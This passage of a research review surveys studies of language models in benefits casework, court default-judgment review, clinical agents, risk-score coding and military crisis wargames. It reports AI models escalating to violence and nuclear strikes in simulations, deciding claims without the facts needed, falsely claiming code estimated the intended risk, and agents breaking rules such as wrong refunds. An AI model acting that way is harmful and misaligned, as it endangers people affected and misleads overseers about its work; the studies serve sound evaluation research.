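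Nava's headline claim is that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by 40% on average. This presumably refers to the randomized experiment, where scores rose from 49% to 70%. That average covers all the simulated chatbots, and more than half of the people who saw suggestions had a nearly perfect one. Nava's own chatbot scored between 76% and 82% on the same tests, which would raise a caseworker's score by 16 to 19 points according to the fitted line, a relative gain of about 32% to 39%. Real caseworkers also ask questions in their own words, without answer options. Nava's chatbot answered 85% of a set of 89 questions correctly with options and 76% without.

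### Reviewing default judgments

Court staff who review debt cases do different work, because most of what they need is already in the file. If a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court can rule for the plaintiff without a trial, which is called a default judgment. Only 6% of defendants respond to debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, so usually nobody but the court challenges the plaintiff's paperwork. The court's staff review as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment a year. Its research attorneys spend about four minutes on each request, and the files average about 55 pages.

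Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant for this work with the court's judges and attorneys. They studied cases from debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and try to collect them. They audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment, 10% should have led to a smaller award, and 32% needed corrections before judgment.

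The assistant checks seven legal requirements and handles each part of a requirement in the same way:

1. It searches the file for the most relevant pages, usually four or ten of them.
2. GPT-4.1 picks out the quotations and tables that bear on the requirement.
3. Ordinary software looks for each one in the original document. It discards any that it can't find and replaces the rest with an exact copy from the file.
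4. GPT-4.1 writes a recommendation of "satisfied" or "not satisfied" from the remaining evidence, with numbered citations that open the original page.

The third step guards against invented quotations, which were common among the references one model gave hospital doctors. It can't ensure that the model interprets a quotation correctly or that the search finds every relevant page.

### Results by requirement

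The participants were 66 law students, not court staff. They had 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Everyone had the case files and the same checklist, but only the assisted group saw the recommendations and citations.

| Requirement | Unaided accuracy | Assisted accuracy | Assistant alone | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the last payment date, and a lawsuit filed within four years of it | 78% | 88% | 87% | 34% |
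| Evidence for the amount owed when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% | 30% |
| Evidence for the debtor's last known address | 85% | 92% | 89% | 31% |
| Evidence for every company that has owned the debt since the write-off | 88% | 93% | 92% | 18% |
| A contract or statement showing that the defendant agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% | 7% |
| A sworn declaration from someone who knows the records | 97% | 99% | 98% | 30% |
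| A final request that asks for no more than the original complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% | 24% |

On average, accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%, and students spent 25.9% less time on each requirement, which would save roughly a minute and a half per case. The accuracy gains were statistically significant only for the first three requirements in the table. The time savings were significant for five requirements, ranging from 24% to 34%, but not for ownership or agreement to the debt.

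The biggest gains came where reviewers had to search many pages for a particular fact. Tracing the ownership of a debt takes reasoning as well as searching, because each sale has to connect with the next. Reviewers could already check quickly whether the debtor had agreed to the debt, because that evidence is usually in one place.

Assisted students did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The caseworkers, by contrast, fell well short of a good chatbot. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations on requirements that unaided students had judged correctly.

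### Would court staff benefit in the same way?

Much of the students' improvement came from rejecting fewer valid cases. For the payment date, based on the published rates, unaided students wrongly rejected about 42 of 172 valid claims, and assisted students about 23. Students caught nearly all of the 32 real defects with or without assistance (29 unaided and 31 assisted).

The court, by contrast, is too lenient. In a random sample of 92 requests, it rejected none on these grounds, although the audit found serious defects in six. A tool that makes overly strict students more lenient may not make court staff stricter. Among the 11 reviews of cases that the court should have refused outright, unaided students rejected eight and assisted students rejected nine.

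The results were more encouraging when the plaintiff had asked for too much money. Unaided students noticed this in 11 of 18 reviews, and assisted students noticed it in 17. Worledge and colleagues warn that the difference comes from one or two cases, presumably because several students reviewed the same ones.

The researchers argue that the study understates the assistant's benefit, because the students working without it had a checklist and more than twice the time that court staff usually spend. A hurried attorney might gain more from the assistant, but might also have less time to open the citations. An experienced attorney already knows where to look in a file, which could reduce the benefit. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court, which should also show whether people keep checking once they are used to the tool.

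There are a few reasons to be cautious about the study. If all 66 students reviewed 12 cases each, there should be 792 reviews, but the analysis compares 204 assisted reviews with 204 unaided ones, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Three law student research assistants reviewed each case to produce the reference answers, which were decided by majority. Their agreement was moderate to substantial on the five requirements where their answers varied, with kappas from 0.50 to 0.77.

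The researchers also tested the assistant for bias by replacing defendants' names with names that suggest a different race or gender. Its average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. The test covered the assistant alone, so it doesn't show whether the reviewers treated those defendants equally.

### Deciding when facts are missing

In a default judgment review, missing evidence counts against the plaintiff, who has to prove the claim. But when the file for a benefits claim lacks a necessary fact, the official should usually ask for it before deciding.

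In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models recognise when a claim for unemployment insurance in Colorado lacks the facts needed to decide it. In one example, an employer permanently cuts a worker's pay from $35 to $25 an hour, and the worker quits within a week. The worker may still qualify for benefits, but only if the cut was unreasonable and the worker objected to it. The description omits whether the worker objected and whether other workers took the same cut. A model may know the rule and still decide the claim without those facts.

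A worker wrongly denied benefits loses income, and one wrongly approved may later have to repay the money. The researchers cite an older automated system in Michigan that falsely accused more than 20,000 people of fraud. It too made decisions without enough evidence, though it wasn't a language model.

The researchers wrote 250 questions with help from the state's labour department and its internal training materials. They left between one and four necessary facts out of 56% of the questions, so the correct response to those was "inconclusive". All the models received the relevant laws and guidance. With an ordinary prompt, the four models answered 84–90% of the complete cases correctly but recognised only 15% of the incomplete ones on average. The models generally did worst when only one fact was missing, since the case then looked nearly complete.

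The ordinary prompt may have made this worse. It asked the model to "provide clear determination and reasoning in one paragraph" and didn't say the model could withhold a decision. The form of the question probably affected the result, as in the triage tests. The researchers therefore also tried longer instructions that told the models to answer "inconclusive" when critical information was missing and to name the missing facts.

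| System | Complete cases decided correctly | Incomplete cases recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, ordinary prompt | 84% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer instructions | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3, ordinary prompt | 90% | 15% |
| Gemini 3, longer instructions | 88% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2, ordinary prompt | 85% | 30% |
| GPT 5.2, longer instructions | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM, ordinary prompt | 90% | 8% |
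| SPEC | 89% | 89% |

The longer instructions helped every model recognise incomplete cases, but GPT 5.2 dropped 17 points on cases it could have decided. Afane and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off. However, Gemini lost only two points, and Sonnet did better on both kinds of case, although it still missed more than half of the incomplete ones.

### A checklist before the decision

The researchers' own method, SPEC, separates the question of whether there is enough information from the question of who should win. It runs the same model several times with different jobs. One run lists everything the law and guidance require. Another compares the list with the facts, quoting the passage that meets each requirement or marking the requirement as unaddressed. A third reviews that work and can overrule it. If *R* is the set of requirements and *F* the facts of the case, the set of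 gaps is

*G* = {*r* in *R* : *F* does not satisfy *r*},

and the system decides the claim only if *G* contains nothing critical. Otherwise it answers "inconclusive" and says what to find out.

With Sonnet 4.5, SPEC was right on 89% of both complete and incomplete cases. The separate runs seem to matter, since accuracy fell to 83% on complete cases and 75% on incomplete ones when a single run did all three jobs. Telling GPT 5.2 to look for gaps while using other reasoning methods could make it far too cautious. In one version, it recognised 96% of incomplete cases but got only 53% of complete ones right.

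In practice, the harm from withholding decisions depends on how many claims are incomplete. The researchers cite another study in which adjudicators sought more facts in 87% of claims, and suggest that SPEC's advantage would be larger in real use. Its advantage would grow over the ordinary prompts but shrink over GPT 5.2 with the longer instructions. If 870 of 1,000 claims were incomplete and the error rates stayed the same, SPEC would decide about 96 of the incomplete claims too soon and fail to decide about 14 of the other 130 correctly. GPT 5.2 with the longer instructions would decide 87 too soon and get 42 of the complete claims wrong or leave them undecided. SPEC's overall accuracy would be 89% and GPT 5.2's would be 87%, a gap of two points compared with nine in the test. With the ordinary prompt, Sonnet would decide about 800 claims too soon.

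SPEC may also work somewhat less well in practice than it did in the tests. The same team designed the method and the questions, and the paper doesn't describe a separate set of questions for developing the method. The researchers made cases incomplete by removing facts, while real files often contain vague statements or conflicting accounts. Newer models may need less help, although the researchers cite an earlier benchmark in which larger models were no better at withholding answers.

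### What made advice easy or hard to check

The caseworkers had the hardest advice to check. Each suggestion included an answer and reasons but no source, and the researchers had asked participants not to look anything up. Caseworkers who didn't already know the rule could judge only whether a suggestion sounded right, and the researchers had deliberately chosen wrong suggestions that sounded plausible.

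The law students could check much of the advice by reading a highlighted line. If the assistant gave 4 December 2022 as the date of the last payment, the student could open the page and see the date, which is much quicker than searching 55 pages. Highlighting helps less when the assistant reports that a document is missing, because no quotation can prove that, and the student would have to search the file to be sure.

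Citations may have contributed to the students' better results, and Worledge and colleagues cite other research in which verifiable evidence reduced overreliance. But their study could not isolate the effect of citations, because it had no group that received recommendations without them. The students were also right 88% of the time unaided, compared with 49% for the caseworkers, and each of their decisions had only two possible answers. Either difference could also have helped them resist bad advice. Gosciak and colleagues are now testing more directly whether citations improve caseworkers' accuracy, though many caseworkers in a busy office might not open the citations.

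A decision based on incomplete facts can be harder to check than one that contains a false statement, because everything in it may be correct. The model can quote the right statute and describe the claim accurately, and the citations make the decision look better supported. To catch the error, an adjudicator has to remember a requirement that the answer never mentions. SPEC's list of unmet requirements would show the adjudicator what is missing and what to ask next. But no adjudicators used it in the study, so its effect on their decisions is unknown.

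## Agents that gather evidence, propose orders or build risk scores

When a file lacks a necessary fact, an agent can look for it instead of waiting for a person to supply it. It works in a loop:

1. It reads what it has so far, such as a patient's symptoms.
2. It chooses an action, such as ordering a blood test.
3. Other software carries out the action and returns the result.
4. It revises its assessment, then either chooses another action or stops and gives an answer.

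Early errors carry forward because each choice depends on what came before. For example, an agent that mistakes a heart attack for heartburn may not order the blood test that would reveal the mistake.

Small error rates add up quickly. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds at an eight-step task only 43% of the time (0.9⁸) if any mistake ruins the result. If it notices and repairs half of its mistakes, each step goes right 95% of the time and the success rate rises to 66%.

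### Success on every run

The same arithmetic applies when an agent repeats a whole task. If an agent does eight independent runs with a 90% chance of success on each, its chance of succeeding in all eight is 43%. Researchers call this measure pass^8. Pass@8 is the chance that at least one of the eight runs succeeds, which for this agent is practically 100%.

Pass@8 is a useful measure for a programmer who can test eight attempts and keep one that works, but it is less useful for a doctor, who usually can't tell which of eight diagnoses is right. Pass^8 is more relevant to a benefits office, where eight people in the same circumstances should get the same correct decision. Consistency also matters in military crisis simulations.

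An average doesn't determine pass^8, as these invented agents show:

| Invented agent | Average success | Succeeds in all eight runs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% success on every task | 90% | 43% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 90% | 58% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% | 90% |

For independent runs, 43% is the lowest figure that a 90% average allows, because any difference between tasks raises it.

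### What improved as agents became more accurate

Rabanser and colleagues measured four aspects of reliability separately and found only small gains in reliability overall. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over about two years up to mid-2026. The agents did tasks from two benchmarks: 165 general assistant tasks from GAIA, such as searching the web and working with files, and 26 simulated airline customer service tasks from τ-bench.

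| Aspect | How the researchers measured it | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Five runs of each task | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Accuracy after rewording requests, changing data formats or making tools fail, compared with normal accuracy | Most models already coped well with changed formats and failing tools; rewording still caused errors, with modest gains in the newest models |
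| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence compared with its results | Calibration clearly improved; discrimination improved on customer service but not on GAIA, and got worse there in some of the newest models |
| Safety | How often an agent broke a rule, and how serious the breach was | Far fewer breaches; wrong charges and refunds remained the most common |

Overall reliability rose moderately on customer service tasks and barely at all on GAIA. The researchers suggest that consistent behaviour may be easier on the customer service tasks because they are more structured. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, which makes them harder to audit even when the answer is right.

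The consistency score is the average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails on a task scores 1, one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Estimating *p* from five runs inflates the score slightly, so an agent with a true success rate of 50% would average 0.2 instead of 0.

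Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score, because averaging could hide a rare disaster among many harmless runs. But their safety score can also hide serious breaches. It subtracts from 1 the rate of breaches multiplied by their average severity, where a minor breach counts as 0.25 and a serious one as 1. An agent that exposes private data in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits minor breaches in 4% of tasks. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic, so a hospital would need to see the serious breaches listed separately. The paper also adds two aspects, recoverability and governability, for agents that act on outside systems or keep a memory. These are broadly whether the system can recover from failures and whether people can keep it under control.

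Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs its own tests, separate from accuracy. A perfect agent would be perfectly consistent, but they point out that current agents are far from perfect. Their results support separate testing for the tasks they studied, but none of those tasks involved medical or legal decisions, and they used only one agent design for each benchmark. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* warns that rankings of agents can change depending on which tasks are sampled and which judge scores them.

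Rabanser and colleagues also argue that reliability matters less when a person reviews the output, because an inconsistent suggestion is then annoying rather than dangerous. That argument seems too optimistic for decision support, since the doctors in Pakistan and the caseworkers in Los Angeles made more mistakes when the advice was wrong.

### Taking histories from clinic patients

Google has tested a conversational agent that took histories from 98 clinic patients under physician supervision. This is closer to practice than a test on written cases, because the agent has to get the facts from someone who may not know which symptoms matter. In the Oxford trial, people often left out details the chatbot needed, and an agent that asks good questions could recover some of them.

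The study had no control group, so it can't show whether the agent took better histories than clinic staff would have, or whether patients benefited. Supervision helped protect patients, but it means the results don't show how the agent would perform unsupervised. Even if none of the 98 patients came to harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 3%. A better test would randomly assign patients to give their history to the agent or to a member of staff, then compare the doctors' diagnoses.

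### How Decision2Care works up a case

An LLM agent usually leaves a transcript of its actions with an explanation, but the explanation may omit the finding that led to a decision. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Decision2Care, an agent that makes its decisions without writing text. At each step, a decision model reads the patient's record and gives a probability for every option on a list, which includes examining the patient, checking vital signs, ordering tests or scans, and giving a final diagnosis. Ordinary software then carries out the most probable action, or orders a particular blood test if its probability is at least 50%.

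The software saves each question, the information available at the time, the probability of every option and the rule it applied. The agent can only choose from a list, which prevents it from inventing tests but also from ordering any test the list leaves out.

The researchers tested it on 546 past emergency admissions to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, covering 12 diseases. They compared it with MIRA-v2, an LLM agent, which they ran with each of three models. Each system worked through every case five times, and the accuracy figures are averages over those runs.

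| | Decision2Care | MIRA-v2 with GPT-OSS-120B | MIRA-v2 with GLM-5 | MIRA-v2 with Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 86.5% | 86.1% | 89.9% | 91.7% |
| Median time per case | 2.2 seconds | 92.7 seconds | 92.4 seconds | 100.1 seconds |
| Cost of one run of all 546 cases | $1.31 | $20.50 | $69.10 | $79.70 |

Decision2Care's accuracy was within the range of MIRA-v2, as Bao and colleagues say, but it was significantly less accurate than MIRA-v2 with either GLM-5 or Claude Sonnet 5. More than half of the gap came from cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), which Decision2Care often coded as gallstones without inflammation. But Decision2Care is much faster and cheaper, so a reviewer can rerun a case many times.

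The average also depends on the mix of diseases. About half of the patients had appendicitis or cholecystitis. Decision2Care diagnosed 99.9% of appendicitis cases correctly, but only 46% of the 21 pneumonia cases and 43% of the seven cases of bleeding around the brain. MIRA-v2 also did poorly on those two. If every disease counted equally, Decision2Care's accuracy would be about 79%.

Its average accuracy was stable, ranging from 85.9% to 87.0% over the five runs. Rewording the questions, reordering the options or changing the record's format changed it by at most about two points. A stable average is weaker evidence than a stable answer for each patient, since answers can become more accurate for some patients and less accurate for others.

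Evaluating an agent on old patient records also makes its job easier in one respect, because the records contain results only for tests that the hospital's doctors ordered at the time. The available results therefore already reflect some of the doctors' judgement about what was worth investigating.

### What the record lets a clinician check

In one case, a patient had pain in the upper right abdomen soon after surgery to remove the gallbladder. From the history alone, the agent gave a probability of 0.89 to cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder the patient no longer had. It gave only 0.05 to the correct diagnosis, pulmonary embolism, which is a blood clot in the lung. This probability was 0.45 after an abdominal scan and 0.96 after a chest scan. A clinician could see in the record both the early mistake and the result that corrected it.

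Across all the cases, the correct disease was ranked most probable 71.4% of the time from the history alone and 93.3% of the time after the work-up. With the new evidence, the leading diagnosis changed from wrong to right in 22.7% of cases and from right to wrong in 0.7%. So the work-up usually corrected early errors, at least when the necessary results were available.

The researchers asked the agent for these diagnostic probabilities separately after each action. The probabilities it assigned to its possible actions, not the diagnostic ones, determined what it did next. The record can therefore show that the agent preferred a chest scan to stopping and that it considered a clot more probable after the scan, but not why the model assigned those probabilities.

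Rerunning the agent with some information removed gives stronger evidence about what a diagnosis depended on. Among 37 pancreatitis cases with results for two pancreatic enzymes, removing those results lowered accuracy by 54 percentage points, while removing any other source of evidence did not change accuracy. Those are the tests that guidelines use for pancreatitis, so the agent was relying on the right evidence.

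Bao and colleagues also used the agent's confidence to decide which diagnoses a clinician should review. At a threshold of 0.70, the agent handled 269 cases without review and got 265 of them right (98.5%). It sent the other 277 to a clinician, including 67 of its 71 errors. A clinician would review about half of all cases and find an error in about one in four. Agreement between five MIRA-v2 runs worked about as well but took far more computation. The researchers tested how well confidence separated right from wrong diagnoses but did not test its calibration, and they say a hospital would need to validate the threshold on its own patients.

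Each of the four confident errors traced back to a single imaging report. One patient had pancreatitis, but an ultrasound report described the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis", and the agent adopted that diagnosis without ordering pancreatic enzyme tests. In the other three cases, the agent reached the expected diagnosis when the report was removed. One of these three may not have been a real error, since the patient had just had surgery for cholecystitis and the agent diagnosed the bleeding that followed.

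This kind of audit is useful after someone has discovered a mistake, but it might not reveal one in time. The agent would not have sent these four cases for review, so to catch the mistakes, a clinician would have had to open the record of a diagnosis that seemed certain and question a radiologist's report.

The agent's confidence fell when the researchers replaced the decisive results with misleading normal ones, which cut accuracy to 22%. The agent then kept only 4% of cases, and 84% of those diagnoses were right. This is better than confidently diagnosing every patient from bad data, but its diagnoses in the cases it kept were less reliable than before.

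### Drug orders and predictions of death

Decision2Care also proposes treatment and then checks its choices against the patient's allergies and kidney function. For one patient with appendicitis and an antibiotic allergy, the check flagged the first two drug combinations, and the agent chose a third. The clinician could see all three choices and the reason for each change.

Among 355 admissions that the systems had diagnosed correctly, an evaluator from earlier research judged that 88.2% of Decision2Care's drug decisions followed guidelines, compared with 81.4% for the care that hospital staff documented on the first day and 58.7% to 79.7% for MIRA-v2. This doesn't show that the agent's orders were safer, because hospital staff may have had good reasons to delay or leave out a drug, and most of the harmful advice in the Kenyan safety review also matched guidelines.

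Its orders also differed considerably from what patients received. On a scale where 100 means complete agreement, they scored 40.3 for matching the classes of drugs patients got on the first day, about the same as the best MIRA-v2 result. The agent recommended removing the appendix in all 147 of the appendicitis cases it diagnosed correctly, while the hospital removed it in 92.5% of those cases. The comparison doesn't show whether the extra operations would have been reasonable.

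The same system predicted deaths within 30 days from information available eight hours after arrival. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it gave the patient who died the higher risk 87% of the time. Three intensive-care clinicians also made predictions for 72 cases. The agent read only about half of the records they received, and its results didn't clearly differ from their average, but 72 cases are too few to prove equal skill.

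Clinicians who reviewed the agent's predictions rated 84% of them at least defensible, but nobody used them in patient care. Bao and colleagues call for prospective studies to test whether the record changes clinicians' decisions and whether patients benefit. They also point out that a prediction of death may partly reflect earlier decisions to limit treatment. If doctors stop treating patients they expect to die, a model can learn to predict both the doctors' decisions and the disease.

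### Choosing the wrong thing to predict

Past decisions cause a similar problem when an agency asks a language model to build a risk score. A child-welfare hotline needs to know how likely a child is to come to harm if nobody investigates. But its old records include children whose families did get an investigation and services, which may have reduced the risk. In this invented example, the outcome is another report to the hotline:

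| Invented group | Reported again if not investigated | Reported again if investigated | Share investigated | Rate in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | 20% | 80% | 28% |
| Group B | 35% | 20% | 10% | 33.5% |

A model trained on all the records would rank Group B as higher risk, although Group A needs help more. It could predict the recorded outcomes very accurately and still direct investigators to the wrong families.

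One solution is to train the model only on cases that the hotline didn't investigate. In symbols, let *X* be the facts known about a family, *Y* the recorded outcome, *T* = 1 if the hotline investigated and 0 if not, and *Y*(0) the outcome without an investigation. The hotline wants

E[*Y*(0) | *X*] = E[*Y* | *X*, *T* = 0].

This works only if, among families with the same recorded facts, those the hotline investigated weren't already at higher risk than those it didn't. If workers investigated families who sounded more worrying on the phone and never recorded why, the uninvestigated cases would make the risk look too low. There must also be some uninvestigated families of every kind.

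Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested whether models handle this problem when asked to write code for a risk score. They gave 11 models a description of the task, a list of variables and ten sample rows, and repeated each request 30 times. One version of the task used synthetic child-welfare records, and others concerned the cost of patients' health care and the earnings of job seekers. The ordinary prompt didn't hint at the problem or state the intended target. Another prompt added context, explaining in plain language how the service affects outcomes and when staff would use the predictions.

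The table shows how often the code predicted the intended outcome. The six older models date from before September 2026. The five newer ones are GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

| Setting | Older models, ordinary prompt | Older models, with context | Newer models, ordinary prompt | Newer models, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% | 51% | 23% | 100% |
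| Health care | 0% | 57% | 2% | 99% |
| Employment | 20% | 51% | 78% | 99% |

With the ordinary child-welfare prompt, 57% of the newer models' responses mentioned that past decisions had affected the outcomes but didn't correct for it in the code. Opus 5.5 wrote 24 of the 34 correct programs, and Fable 5.1 wrote seven. The models may have done better on employment because the data came from a study that often appears in the research literature.

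Of the 86 responses that mentioned the problem without fixing it, 63 included an explicit warning that the code didn't estimate what would happen without an investigation, so they were not necessarily dishonest. Since the prompt hadn't specified that target, such a response could be reasonable for a statistician, who would read the warning and change the code, but someone with less training might run the code unchanged.

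Context nearly solved the problem for the newer models, but a user who can explain how past decisions distort the data already understands much of the problem. The result is therefore more reassuring for an expert who wants to save time than for an office with no statistician. The older models also made more misleading claims when given context, such as saying that the code estimated the intended risk when it didn't. Their rate of such claims was 3.8% with the ordinary prompt and 8.1% across the three versions that added context. For the newer models, it was about 1% or lower in both cases.

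Someone still has to check the assumptions behind correct code. When Zhang and Coston told the newer models to train only on people who hadn't received the service, every program did so, but only 21% of the responses named an assumption that the method requires. Another language model scored the responses. A researcher checked 105 of the newer models' responses, and the two agreed on whether the code had the right target in 104 of them.

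Experts may not catch a bad choice of target either. Zhang and Coston cite a randomized study from Anthropic in which each expert analyst worked with an agent instructed to favour particular choices. The experts went along with the favoured option in 86% of decisions such as what to measure and whom to compare. The prediction-target test didn't include users, so it can't show how often a wrong target would reach a working risk score.

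### Agents that write clinical checklists

A risk score that staff can work out by hand is easier to inspect. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) introduces AgentScore, which uses language models to design such scores but not to apply them. The finished checklist gives one point for each statement that is true of the patient and sets the number of points at which a patient counts as high risk.

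1. One agent proposes rules, such as a drop in lung function of at least 15%. It sees a description of the data and summary statistics but no individual patient's record.
2. Ordinary software tests each rule on patient data and rejects those that predict poorly or overlap too much with rules it has already kept.
3. A second agent rejects rules that make no clinical sense.
4. A third agent assembles a short checklist and revises it in response to test results. Software then sets the threshold for high risk.

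The researchers used GPT-5 for the agents and tested the method on eight prediction tasks with American hospital data. They measured AUROC, the chance that a risk score ranks a patient who has the outcome above one who doesn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.73 |
| Logistic regression | 0.72 |
| AgentScore | 0.71 |
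| FasterRisk, which gives items different numbers of points | 0.68 |
| Optimal Checklists, which selects from a fixed set of rules | 0.62 |
| Language model without the software checks | 0.59 |

AgentScore therefore produced a much simpler score with little loss of accuracy. The last row suggests that much of its performance came from the software checks. AgentScore had the best result among the simple scoring methods on only three of the eight tasks, so a hospital would need to compare methods on its own problem.

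Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues also tested two checklists on patients from outside the institution or country that supplied the training data. One, which predicted deaths in intensive care, ranked patients better than two established scores, SOFA and SAPS-I. The other, built from British data on cystic fibrosis, a disease that damages the lungs, outperformed lung-transplant guidelines and a simple lung-function cut-off in Canadian patients. These results are encouraging, but the comparison somewhat favoured AgentScore because its checklists were trained to predict the outcome in the test, while SOFA describes organ failure and the transplant guidelines help doctors decide whom to refer.

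The paper's example for cystic fibrosis is short enough to check in full. A patient gets one point for each of these:

- lung function at least 15% below the best of the past five years
- lung function at or below 50% of the predicted level
- lung function at or below 30% of the predicted level
- at least 15 days of intravenous antibiotics in hospital, or 20 at home

Two points mean high risk. Anyone at or below 30% gets two points, so the checklist flags everyone that a 30% cut-off would flag, plus others. A clinician can see this in a minute, which would be difficult with a complex model. The paper also describes the checklist as a one-year score in the text but a three-year score in the table.

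Eighteen clinicians from six countries compared four AgentScore checklists with FasterRisk versions and were told to assume that both were equally accurate. They preferred AgentScore in 85% of judgments about fit with the style of guidelines, 71% about ease of use at the bedside and 81% about which they would rather deploy. Overall, 67% chose AgentScore, 6% chose FasterRisk and 28% had no preference.

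The instructions removed accuracy from the choice, so these answers concern the format. The significance tests treated the 72 judgments on each question as independent, although each clinician made four of them, so the evidence is weaker than the tests suggest. None of the clinicians used a checklist with a patient, and the researchers say the scores are not intended for clinical use.

A readable checklist can still be built to predict the wrong outcome. AgentScore's software tests how well each rule predicts the recorded outcome, but it can't detect that past treatment changed that outcome. For example, if a transplant kept some very ill patients alive, their records could make severe lung disease look less dangerous unless the researchers handled transplants separately. A clinician could check every point on the list and miss this, because the problem is in the data used to choose the rules.

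## Language models in military crisis simulations and planning

Researchers often put language models into wargames, which are simulated crises with fixed rules, because they can't test advice about nuclear war on past cases the way they can test a medical risk score on patient records.

A language model could play a country and decide what it does, advise a commander who makes the decision, or draft courses of action. A course of action is a plan for a specific task, such as which aircraft to send and by what route. Evidence about one of these jobs doesn't automatically apply to another. For example, a model that plans fuel stops well may still give terrible advice about whether to start a war.

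### Simulated nations in 2024

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put models in charge of eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear strikes. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in a neutral scenario, ten times after an invasion and ten times after a cyberattack. All eight nations in a run used the same model.

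The escalation score adds up points for a nation's actions each day: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for ordinary business, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear action. These are the averages in the neutral scenario:

| Model | Violent, non-nuclear actions per run | Nuclear actions per run | Escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 0 | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.4 | 1.2 | 20.9 |
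| Claude 2.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 6.0 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 16.3 | 20.4 | 19.1 |

The escalation score can be misleading. Llama-2-Chat sometimes used violence and even nuclear weapons, but it scored lower than GPT-4, which used neither. GPT-4 took about three times as many actions in total, and its frequent posturing raised its score.

No model significantly de-escalated in any scenario. Average scores were always higher at the end than at the start, though most of the increases weren't statistically significant. GPT-3.5 had the largest, from 10.15 to 26.02 in the neutral scenario. (The paper calls this a rise of 256%, but it is 156%.)

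The table includes a rare comparison of a commercial model with and without RLHF, which GPT-4-Base hadn't gone through. About 7% of GPT-4-Base's actions were nuclear, while GPT-4 took no nuclear actions. Later training probably made the model less violent, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF because GPT-4-Base also lacked other training in following instructions and saw less of the game's history.

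### Experts and models in the same wargame

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave people and language models the same simulated crisis near Taiwan. Players first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then responded after it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The conference version covers 107 national security experts in 21 teams, plus GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The latest version (2024) covers 214 experts in 48 teams and adds GPT-4o. The researchers ran 80 simulated games for each model configuration.

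The models had to imitate a team of experts, including the discussion between its members. In the conference version, GPT-3.5 didn't differ significantly from the experts in how often it chose each of 13 of the 21 possible actions. For GPT-4, this was true of eight actions. There were so few human teams that the comparison could have missed some real differences.

The models were poor at imitating different kinds of people. Describing every simulated player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to their choices. The players also rarely disagreed with each other. If newer models have the same weakness, they could give an officer much the same prediction for a cautious opponent as for a reckless one.

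Longer simulated discussions generally led the models to make more aggressive choices. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human teams' level of aggression, while GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than the human teams.

### Scoring the difference between two plans

Changes in a decision are easy to see when a model chooses from a list of actions, but a real adviser would write a plan in free text. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked five models to recommend a course of action to the president in a similar crisis. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. In each of 20 simulations per model, the model answered the same prompt 20 times, and the researchers compared all 190 pairs of answers.

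They compared the answers with BERTScore, which works in three steps:

1. A language model turns each word piece into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context.
2. Software matches each piece in one text with the most similar piece in the other.
3. It combines the similarities into one number, where 1 means that the texts are identical.

The inconsistency score is 1 minus BERTScore, averaged over all the pairs.

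To check whether the score separates changes in wording from changes in meaning, the researchers had GPT-4o mini rewrite answers to general-knowledge questions. The average score was 0.08 when it replaced words with synonyms, 0.17 when it reordered the text, and 0.37 when it changed the meaning but kept the wording as similar as possible. The researchers took a score of 0.25 or more as a sign of some difference in meaning. All five models' plans differed by more than a change of wording would explain, and GPT-4 was the least consistent.

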